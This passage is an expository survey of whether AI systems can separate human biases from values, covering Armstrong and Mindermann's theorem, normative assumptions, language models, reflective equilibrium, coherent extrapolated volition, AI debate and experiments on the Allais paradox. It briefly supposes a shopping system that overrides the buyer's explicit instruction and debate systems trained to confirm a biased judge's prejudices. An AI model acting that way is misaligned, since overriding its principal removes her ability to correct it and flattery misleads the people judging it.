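There are three reasons to think that the sensible explanation is complex. First, it has to contain much more than the word "anchoring". It has to specify how far each irrelevant number moves each bid, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are more susceptible. Even for the simplified buyer, it includes a fact that is missing from the policy, that $10 is the right bid. Second, people's judgements about rationality vary. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so an explanation that matches human judgement would have to specify whose judgement it matches. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of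 years without success, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not a proof.

These reasons do not show that the sensible explanation is more complex than the policy. The explanation may be very complex, but human behaviour is extremely complex too. If the brain really does work by combining something like p with something like R, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain both. Describing a degenerate pair would then take the same program plus a few more symbols, so the sensible explanation would be the simplest. This is compatible with everything that Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

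Gorman and Armstrong later argue that the planner and reward together contain strictly more information than the policy, or H(R, p) > H(π), where H measures uncertainty. This follows because many planner-reward pairs fit the same policy, but it does not rank those pairs by length.

The conjecture has a better defence. The sensible pair can be used to calculate how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one, and for a real person this shortfall varies between situations. Under the degenerate pairs, the person either never errs or always errs by the same amount. The sensible pair therefore contains a detailed record of human error, which makes it longer than the degenerate pairs unless a short program can extract that record from the policy. Nobody has found such a program, which makes the conjecture plausible, but this failure is still most of the evidence for it.

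#### Small differences in length

The sign-flipped pair is nearly as simple as the sensible one, whether or not the conjecture is true. But a small difference in simplicity can make a large difference in probability, because the usual way of converting one to the other halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the sensible explanation is 1,024 times as probable as the flipped one, and a system that follows Occam's razor would choose correctly with great confidence.

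One of the NIPS reviewers raised a similar problem with a draft of the paper. The reviewer noted that "among the simplest" might cover an enormous number of explanations unless the paper could limit the size of the constants, but still expected the central claim to hold.

It is also unclear which of the two explanations needs the minus signs that would make it longer. A programmer can write a planner that maximises reward or one that minimises penalty, and neither program is obviously longer. A small difference in length could favour the wrong sign as easily as the right one.

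#### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol "0" and every alternative is very long. Their result is false in that language. The complexities that two languages assign to the same explanation differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the languages chosen and can be arbitrarily large. Which languages are reasonable is an open question.

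This weakens the theorem less than it may seem to, because whoever invents the language with the convenient "0" must already know which explanation is sensible. The judgement about bias is then part of the language, so the system still depends on an assumption that did not come from behaviour.

The sensible explanation may feel simple to people because they already know a great deal about minds. "The number threw her off" is a short sentence in English only because the listener has that knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skills, which seem easy to people but are very hard to program.

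Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner remains among the simplest explanations when the measure also counts a program's running time. The other two degenerate pairs also remain among the simplest if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three, but it would probably allow mixtures, such as a buyer who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

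#### The comparison with physics

The argument may seem to prove too much, because a similar construction is possible in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began empty and that its only law is a complete list of everything that happens. Given the list of events, this explanation takes only a few extra symbols. If such constructions defeated Occam's razor, they would also defeat it in physics, where it seems to work.

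Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that the two cases differ in what happens after the choice. If general relativity and a rival theory make identical predictions about everything, a scientist can safely use either. Two explanations of the buyer can also make identical predictions, but the shopping system should bid $10 under one and $20 under the other. A defender of the objection can reply that physicists also want to know what would happen in situations that never arise, where the list of events would not help them. But the buyer's policy already covers such situations and still does not determine her values.

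*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) raises a more general doubt about using simplicity to make decisions. The economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to choose among equally well-supported hypotheses by criteria such as simplicity. He admitted that the choice would be partly arbitrary but did not explain why they should choose only one. A decision-maker could instead keep all the hypotheses and look for an action that does reasonably well under each. This is sound advice when there are few hypotheses, but the regret bound shows how little it can guarantee when they include every reward function.

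### Evidence other than choices

The theorem concerns only behaviour, and people have other evidence about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss one kind themselves, with an example from poker. A player holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent is acting confidently. She calls his bet, so they show their cards and the better hand wins the money. Her call fits two explanations. She may want the money and trust the probabilities, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

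An observer who could read her decision procedure might be able to tell her biases from her values. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the observer knows that the part labelled "estimated chance of winning" represents that estimate, and a human brain has no such labels.

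Even a complete account of an agent's decision procedure does not always show whether its behaviour reflects a bias or a value. *humans have no values* describes an agent that presses one button until an observer flips a switch, then presses another button until the observer flips the switch back. This is the agent's entire program, yet the post lists three plausible reward functions for it. For example, the agent may value pressing the first button, in which case the switch makes it malfunction, or it may value pressing whichever button the switch selects, in which case it works perfectly. The agent is much simpler than a person, so the example does not show that a brain would be equally ambiguous.

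The buyer might also explain afterwards that she overpaid because the number had confused her. In the formalism, this remark is just more behaviour, which an indifferent planner could produce as easily as a bid. To use the remark as evidence, the system must assume that she is honest and understands her own reasons. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* likewise states that declarations can distinguish the possible worlds if they are reliable.

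People may not always be right about their own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that their answers about their values change with the order of the questions. Still, assuming that people are often right about their mistakes is a much weaker assumption than a complete model of human error.

Experiments such as the one Biechy and colleagues propose, in which a system makes a user's favourite option fail, also need assumptions. Someone with only a passive record of the user's behaviour can learn from such a test, because the record may not include how the user reacts to repeated failure. The system that Armstrong and Mindermann imagine already has this information, so the test would add nothing. Biechy and colleagues can find the bias because they consider only a few kinds of user.

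### The assumptions that people share

The AI researcher Stuart Russell has questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong reports this objection in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*.

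Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous to say that a chess player who reliably plays winning moves is trying to lose. But the theorem shows that simplicity alone does not rule this explanation out, because it differs from the explanation that the player is trying to win only by two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planning. People reject it because they assume that experts are usually good at getting what they want, especially when the stakes are high.

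That assumption works well for Kasparov but badly for biases. In the buyer's case, it rules out the anti-greedy explanation, in which she always fails, but favours the greedy explanation, in which she never makes a mistake and simply values paying more after a high number. The suggestion that a good reward function should itself predict most of what a person does also rules out the most absurd explanations but tends to count errors as values.

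To identify anchoring, the system needs a different assumption, for example that a random number cannot change how much someone values chocolates. That assumption rules out both the greedy and the anti-greedy explanations, though it does not settle whether the right bid is $10 or $20. The system could check what the buyer bids when she sees no number, but it would then have to assume that this bid is free of error.

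People constantly judge which of each other's actions reflect biases and which reflect values, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption, given by Gorman and Armstrong, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and is not enjoying it. Programmers may add assumptions like this without noticing when they correct "obvious errors" in their data or label it in ways that seem natural.

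This explains well how people can agree, but agreement does not show that the assumptions are right. People who share an assumption will make the same mistakes with it. For example, people tend to overestimate how rational others are.

Weak assumptions can still be useful. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, learning the planner and the rewards together worked only when the researchers assumed that people plan fairly well. In an introduction to a post by Armstrong, Shah asked whether machine learning could learn biases and rewards at the same time, and summarised the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

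How much a system can learn also depends on what it assumes about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two assumptions about someone who is still learning how to act. A system that assumes only that the person's average losses from bad choices shrink towards zero can learn their favourite action in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. If it instead assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, it can estimate the whole reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error. This stronger assumption gives a more detailed answer but describes people less accurately.

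Despite their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions about planners and rewards, combined with data, will be enough to separate biases from values. One candidate from philosophy is to accept whatever people would endorse after reflecting on their own judgements, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider the existing versions too vague and disputed.

### Whether a language model could learn the assumptions

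Armstrong later proposed using language models to supply the normative assumptions that he and Gorman had thought too complex to list by hand. A model trained on many remarks about mistakes, regrets and excuses would probably identify the sensible explanation of the buyer's behaviour at once, as most people would.

This does not contradict the theorem. The model learns from the text to predict what people call a mistake, and the developer adds the assumption that what people call a mistake usually is one. That assumption is still normative, but it is short enough to write down, and it replaces a list that nobody could complete.

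Another of Armstrong's posts, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, explains why the second step needs its own justification. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, a practice that can be judged by whether the predictions come true. Armstrong wants to attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and accurate predictions do not show that this has succeeded. A model could predict both the buyer's bids and her friends' comments on them without settling what the chocolates are worth to her.

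The method should work best where people agree on what counts as a bias. Few would claim, for example, that a random number makes chocolates more valuable. It will work less well for disputed biases, because the text contains both sides of the dispute. A model trained on both Kahneman and Gigerenzer learns two standards for the surgery case, and someone still has to choose between them. People's views on such questions can also change quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

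The model may also learn common misconceptions about human error, such as the exaggerated view of human rationality that Liu and colleagues found. Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, and older text describes the resulting behaviour as normal. A model that relies on what people call mistakes is likely to miss any biases that nobody has noticed yet.

Even a correct explanation would leave open what a system should do about the bias. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism, a system that maximises a person's reward function has a reason to take decisions away from anyone who is less than fully rational, since it could make better decisions than they do. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination. A shopping system that accepts the sensible explanation would bid $10 even when the buyer tells it to bid $20, because it would attribute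 her instruction to the high number. If the chocolates were in fact worth $20 to her, she could lose them and have no way to correct the system.

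## The view that people's own reflection should decide

A shopping system could tell the buyer that the number was random and that people who see high numbers tend to bid more, then let her bid again rather than overrule her. If she lowers her bid to $10, she has rejected the number's influence. If she thinks it over and still bids $20, the chocolates may really be worth that much to her.

As a general test, some philosophers and AI researchers count an influence on judgement as a bias if the person would disown it after thinking it through with good information. In the surgery case, the company could show the rater both drafts again and point out that the figures match. A rater who had taken the word "survival" as a recommendation would probably withdraw the preference, while one who thinks that chatbots should break medical news gently would keep it. The company could then tell the two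 raters apart, even though they had originally chosen the same draft.

This view still depends on the normative assumption that reflection improves people's judgements, but it lets people apply their own standards of good reasoning instead of a researcher's.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls described the best-known procedure for this kind of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes confidently, when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may revise either, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

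The surgery rater might accept the principle that two descriptions of the same facts deserve the same response. Her preference for the survival wording conflicts with that principle, so she could give up the preference. Rawls's procedure also allows her to revise the principle instead, for example by narrowing it to cover choosing a treatment but not talking to a frightened patient. Someone who gives the wrong answer about Linda doesn't have that second option, because they can't make the answer right by changing the rules of probability.

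Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, use the same term for something more ambitious. They define human values as roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". On this view, an AI system should aim for the answer a person would give if she had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think, and other people had pointed out her biases. A person can follow Rawls's procedure for a handful of judgements, but nobody will be in this ideal position, so someone has to estimate the answer. Irving and Askell also say it is unclear whether the idea is well defined for real people.

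### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI system could make this estimate for all of humanity. He introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

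To extrapolate someone's volition is to predict what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky lists several:

- They know more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see and prefer a simpler way.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include it.
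- They have "grown up farther together", which means that the prediction includes how people would influence each other, and not just what each would become alone in a padded cell.

The prediction should also leave out any desire that the person would not want it to take into account.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far such a prediction can be trusted. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.

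The system would then act on wishes that cohere across people. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not justify filling people's lives with them. Yudkowsky later demoted these rules to suggestions because he wanted humanity's extrapolated wishes to be able to replace the whole procedure.

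The post *What I Think, If Not Why* puts a similar idea in terms closer to Rawls's. The AI system would combine the possible reflective equilibria of the human species, then replace its own code with the code that had the most coherent support among them.

All of this describes a goal rather than a method. Yudkowsky called the step that turns knowledge of Fred's brain into a prediction of his volition "something complicated", and he expected that an AI system would have to learn to do it.

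Yudkowsky also advises people not to treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting each other's considered wishes and too eager to interfere. A human adviser should therefore bid $20 if the buyer insists on it after hearing about anchoring. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI system needs different precautions, because explaining a danger and then obeying the dangerous wish would not help the person.

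### Drawing out reflection through debate

Irving and Askell suggest a more practical way to approximate reflection. Two AI systems debate a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win.

In their example, one system proposes that someone go on holiday to Alaska, and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge has to follow the argument but does not have to think of the passport problem or its solution. In the surgery case, if one system claimed that the survival draft described a safer operation, the other could point out that the two figures describe the same risk.

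Irving and Askell hope that telling the truth will be the best way to win a debate, because an honest opponent can expose a lie. Whether it is depends on the judge. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could reach a better verdict than she would have alone. But if she enjoys having her prejudices confirmed, she will reward whichever system confirms them, and training will make both systems better at doing so. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves judgement above some threshold of ability and worsens it below, but they don't know which side of the threshold most people are on.

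Language models in 2019 could not debate well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge. They had tried a few informally. In one, two players argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. In another, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a judge without the relevant training picked the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest expert could not have known this, so in a later debate the judge could ask questions.

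Both tests used questions with known answers. The surgery rater's question has no known answer that could be used to check whether the debate revealed her values or merely persuaded her.

### Whether people disown their errors

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people correct their choices when they reflect. The best-known case is the Allais paradox. In one version, a person chooses first between gambles A and B, then between C and D, with outcomes that depend on drawing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100.

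| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it is certain, and then D, because the bigger prize seems worth a slightly lower chance of winning. But tickets 12–100 pay the same under A and B, and the same under C and D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. According to the sure-thing principle, outcomes that are the same under both options should not affect the choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

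Leonard Savage had included this principle in his theory of rational choice, yet he broke it when he first encountered the paradox. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount, he then convinced himself he had made an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed fortune, while someone who picks D and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway.

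In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. Their participants made both choices, read an argument against what they had done, and chose again. Most of those who had violated the principle did so again, and violations remained the most common pattern. But as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, the study had only 29 participants and the money was imaginary.

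Economists later repeated the experiment with 147 participants and real payments. Of the 60 people who had broken the principle, 32 followed it after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument against it. The number of people who broke it therefore barely changed, from 60 to 61.

The kind of violation did change. People can violate the principle by choosing A and D, which Allais defended, or B and C, for which the economists knew of no good argument. The two were about equally common at first, but after people read the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations were A and D. Reflection seems to have removed many choices that people had no reason for and encouraged the one they had just read an argument for.

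#### Letting people choose the rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 participants, mostly students, which of six standard rules of rational choice they wanted to follow. One rule, transitivity, requires a person who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. About 85% wanted a given rule to make choices on their behalf. Only about 10% wanted its opposite, which for transitivity would be to choose C over A. This suggests that participants were not just agreeing with whatever the researchers showed them.

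The participants then chose among gambles that earlier studies had found likely to produce violations. People who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who had not endorsed it broke it 24% of the time. The difference was not significant.

When participants had broken a rule they endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule and their choices side by side. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. The remaining cases were mixed. The researchers count the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

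The result was weaker for the rule closest to the sure-thing principle, where 34% changed their choices and 16% dropped the rule. In a shorter online experiment on the same rule, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit it. They may have had more careless errors to correct, or been more willing to defer to a rule.

#### Showing people why they might break a rule

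Herweg and colleagues suspected that this design favoured the rules. The absurd opposites may have made the standard rules look more attractive, and nothing on the screen showed participants why they might want to break one.

One of their examples concerns dominance, the rule that a person should prefer one gamble to another if it gives as good a chance or better of winning any given amount or more, and a strictly better chance for some amount. Both gambles in the example pay €30 with a probability of 20%, but the first pays €9 with a probability of 42% and the second with a probability of 38%, so dominance requires choosing the first. However, the same random number decides both gambles, and whenever the second pays €30, the first pays nothing. Someone who hates finding out what she has missed might therefore choose the second.

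Herweg and colleagues dropped the opposite rules and showed which outcomes of the two gambles would occur together. They also let all participants, including those who had never endorsed the rule, revise everything. Each of 237 participants considered four rules, giving 948 cases. In a quarter of the cases, participants had clearly broken a rule either by mistake or on purpose. About 30% of these were mistakes, in which participants ended up endorsing the rule and changing their choices. In the other 70%, they rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes were about as common as deliberate violations.

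The 70% figure may be too high, because a participant who broke a rule she had not endorsed and then changed nothing would count as having broken it on purpose, even if she had given the rule no thought. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% has the opposite weakness, since a participant who changed her choices might have been following the rule on the screen rather than her own judgement.

The experiments show that people reject some of their own choices when they see them clearly, so reflection is a useful test for careless errors. For disputed principles, the result of reflection depends heavily on which reasons people see. Aversion to regret could be a bias or a value, and many people did not reject it when they had the chance. All these experiments involved gambles, mostly for small sums, so they give little evidence about how people would revise their moral judgements.

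### Whether the result depends on the starting point

Two people who care about the same things might reach different conclusions after reflection because they heard different arguments, or the same arguments in a different order. Their conclusions would then depend partly on what they heard and when. In the experiment with 147 people, each argument moved a sizeable group towards the view it supported. A company that wanted its raters to disown a preference could choose which argument to show them.

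One reply is to show everyone both arguments. In a related experiment, people who read both were about as likely to change their choice as those who read only the argument against it. This suggests that they were weighing the arguments rather than obeying the experimenter, but the result of a longer process might still depend on the order of its steps.

Yudkowsky accepts that the problem may be permanent. Programmers have to start with some definition of volition, and different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He does not mind this, as long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live". But recognising a good outcome then requires a standard that is independent of the procedure.

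His treatment of spread is a better answer. Where the prediction varies widely, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the variation is too great, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely. The system would then correct only influences that a person would reject after almost any course of reflection, such as a mistake about which box holds the diamond. It would identify fewer biases, but with more confidence.

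A large change in knowledge may also leave little of the original person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a modern computer scientist, who cares about an abstract question about patterns on a grid. Yudkowsky himself raises a similar problem. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer, he would need years of education before he could say how to program an AI system, and the Fred of today might not recognise the person who answered. Yudkowsky replies that some of Fred's present wishes still apply. Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what either is.

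### Whether people can see their own biases

Because people are partly blind to their own biases, they may endorse one even after careful thought. The surgery rater might conclude that the survival draft is better written. People also do not always follow the standards they endorse. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment broke rules they had endorsed about as often as rules they had not endorsed.

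Other people can often see what a person misses, and debate relies on this. The rater only has to recognise the framing effect when a debater points it out, not discover it. Irving and Askell acknowledge that some judges will refuse to recognise it, and suggest selecting good judges or training them. In research on forecasting world events, brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. Whether training would work as well for judging debates about values is unknown.

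Yudkowsky's procedure would look inside people's minds instead of depending on what they say about themselves. The system would find that Fred hates Steve and predict what Fred would want without the hatred. But Fred might hear this explanation and still insist that Steve must die for the good of others. Fred's actual reflection would then differ from the predicted one, and the system would decide between them.

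The main difficulty for this view is that the reflection researchers can observe contains errors, and nobody can observe the ideal reflection that would contain fewer. Whoever builds the system therefore has to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. Removing Fred's hatred seems like an improvement. Removing his special concern for his friends might make him more impartial, but he might not want to be. Yudkowsky would exclude a change that Fred would not want, but Fred's view of the change might itself be biased.

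Yudkowsky considers appointing a person as a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome once and either approve or reject it. He is wary of this because someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage. The judge's veto could likewise let present-day biases block the moral progress that the procedure is supposed to allow.

### Whether different people would agree

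Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing even in reflective equilibrium. They suggest that an AI system should then choose an action that every side would find reasonable, or wait while people discuss the question further. Waiting is sensible before a decision that might be catastrophic, but it is less useful for a chatbot that must choose today how to word its description of an operation to a patient.

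Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to combine people's reflections without requiring full agreement. They asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what they thought was important in each situation, to identify the values behind their opinions. Participants also read short stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.

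The researchers call the result a moral graph. Each value is a point, and an arrow runs from one value to another if participants judged the second wiser in that situation. The values that participants favoured in these comparisons become the chatbot's target. A participant can therefore hold one value and still recognise another as wiser, as Fred might if he heard a good argument.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. This is encouraging evidence that people can accept such a procedure. It does not show that the favoured values are free of bias, because participants used their ordinary judgement to decide which values were wiser. If most of them shared a bias, the arrows would tend to point towards values that reflect it, and adding more participants would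 not correct this.

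## The view that there are no separate values beneath the biases

Modelling a bias, adding normative assumptions and asking people to reflect are all ways of trying to separate what a person wants from their errors. The most radical position in the debate is that, for many choices, people have no wants that exist separately from those errors.

In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Psychologists usually explain the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

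Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the explanation does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Someone who holds the subtraction view would try to recover what the mug was really worth to a student. On the radical view, the mug may have had no settled worth to the student before the researchers asked.

### The inner rational agent

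Economists traditionally judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. When experiments showed that preferences vary with wording, timing and display, many economists turned to preference purification. They try to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned without error, and judge policies by that instead. In their book *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

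Some economists have turned this idea into a calculation. Suppose a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues proposed applying the subtraction method by fitting a model of how the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses. The physician would then replace the distorted values with undistorted ones and choose accordingly.

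Infante and colleagues doubt that the calculation corrects an error. In the Allais paradox, many people give more weight to the difference between a 100% and a 99% chance of a fortune than to the difference between 11% and 10%. The model represents their choices as if they had misjudged the probabilities, but the experimenter has told them the probabilities, and they could presumably repeat them correctly. The model may predict their choices well without describing how they reasoned.

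According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They do not accuse anyone of believing this literally. In a reply to a critic, *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), they explain that the inner agent stands for an assumed capacity to form preferences that stay the same across contexts once errors are removed. They argue that psychology gives no reason to think people have this capacity.

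Their main example is a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever is at the front of the counter. Food at the front attracts more attention, so its good points count for more in the customer's decision. This explains equally well why a customer takes cake when cake is at the front and why he takes fruit when fruit is there. Calling one choice an error adds nothing to the explanation.

Kahneman distinguishes a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, reflective System 2. System 2 evolved later, and Kahneman describes it as helping when System 1 runs into difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that such a support system can rank every option by itself, as a rational agent beneath the biases would have to.

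These points about psychology are not enough to refute purification. A complete explanation of how a child arrived at 7 × 8 = 54 might not need the word "error" either, but the answer would still be wrong by the standard of arithmetic. A purifier who calls the cake a mistake needs a similar standard for choosing desserts, and the obvious candidate is correct reasoning.

### A flawless reasoner in the cafeteria

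To test whether correct reasoning can do this, Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe. He takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front, and would pay slightly more to get it. The cafeteria director wants to satisfy the preference Joe would have without his limitations, so she needs to know what he would choose if he had none.

They call this version SuperReasoner. He has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but otherwise he is exactly like Joe. He knows precisely how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.

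He cannot work out from this knowledge how much health he should give up for a given amount of enjoyment. If there were a correct formula for weighing the two, he could apply it instantly, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Suppose his reasoning leaves the question open. He has the same feelings as Joe, so he still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front. He could resist if he had concluded that the other food was better, but he has not. He breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination, so his choice can vary with the display even though he makes no mistake.

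Under this argument, SuperReasoner can accept that moving the cake forward does not make it better. The cake's position influences him only because the relevant considerations have not settled his choice.

A critic might answer that a fully rational person must have a complete ranking of the options, perhaps because people whose preferences shift can be exploited. A trader could sell such a person the cake, move the fruit forward, and charge her a fee to swap the cake for the fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that someone who refuses every exchange is also safe from exploitation, although no fixed ranking explains her behaviour. If rationality did require a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent the part Joe lacked, so the director would not be discovering a preference that Joe already had.

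Infante and colleagues find the same gap in how Savage convinced himself that he had made an error in the Allais paradox. He asked himself whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his choice in the second pair of gambles. But his answer was a third inclination, added to two that already conflicted, and he decided to trust it. This gave him consistent preferences he could accept, but it did not show that he had held them all along.

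The thought experiment shows that choices can vary with context without error, but not how often this happens, because Infante and colleagues assume that SuperReasoner's reasoning does not settle which option to choose. They accept that some choices are plain mistakes. For example, energy companies sometimes sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers who find the tariffs confusing often fail to choose the cheapest. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no such ranking for mugs and desserts.

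### Preferences that people construct when asked

To explain more generally why choices vary in this way, psychologists have argued that people often form a preference when they are asked a question or given a choice, instead of recalling one they already have. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic collected much of the evidence for this theory in *The Construction of Preference* (2006).

The philosopher Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, illustrates the theory with a vegetarian in a Chinese restaurant. She is unlikely to order a steak, but she may make up a ranking of the unfamiliar vegetarian dishes on the spot, and the ranking might have been different at another time of day, in other company or if the menu had used another font. Her preferences are therefore not arbitrary, but her long-standing commitments settle only some of her choices.

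The way researchers ask can also change the answer. They can have someone choose between two options, or ask how much money each is worth to her. For some pairs, people tend to choose one option but put a higher price on the other, which psychologists call preference reversal. Infante and colleagues note that neither method is obviously biased, since choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental operations. An AI company must similarly decide whether to ask raters to compare two answers or to score each one separately.

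The theory is consistent with people having some wishes before they face a choice. The vegetarian presumably has wishes about taste, health and cost before she reads the menu, and these may be much more stable than any ranking she builds from them.

### When a supposed bias is not an error

Other researchers argue that many so-called biases are not errors, because these ways of thinking serve people well given their surroundings and their limited time and information. This differs from the argument of Infante and colleagues, who deny that there is always a hidden preference.

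Gigerenzer uses the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a rule of thumb and the environment where someone uses it. For example, a person who has to say which of two foreign cities is larger can pick the one she has heard of. This works because people tend to hear more about large cities, but it would fail for cities that are famous for some other reason. Markowitz's equal division of his retirement savings is another example. On this view, whether a rule is a bias depends on where people use it.

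The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a mathematical version called resource rationality, which counts thinking as a cost. Roughly, the best strategy is the one that maximises:

expected value of the resulting choice − cost of the time and effort

Anchoring can be rational by this measure. Suppose the box of chocolates is worth $10 to the buyer, but she sees a high random number and starts from $20. Each second of thought halves her error, so her intended bid falls to $15, $12.50, $11.25 and then about $10.63. If a second of her time is worth 50 cents, the fourth second is worthwhile because it saves her about 63 cents. She should stop there, because a fifth would save only about 31 cents. After a low number, she would stop a little below $10 for the same reason. Her bids would depend on an irrelevant number even though she was using her time well.

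This calculation depends on a hidden value, the $10 that the chocolates are assumed to be worth. Without it, nobody could judge whether another second of thought was worth the effort. Resource rationality is therefore compatible with the subtraction view, and can even help it by supplying a more realistic planner, for which thinking takes time and effort. It also doesn't imply that a machine should copy the buyer, since a shopping system that can think with almost no effort has no reason to stop at $10.63.

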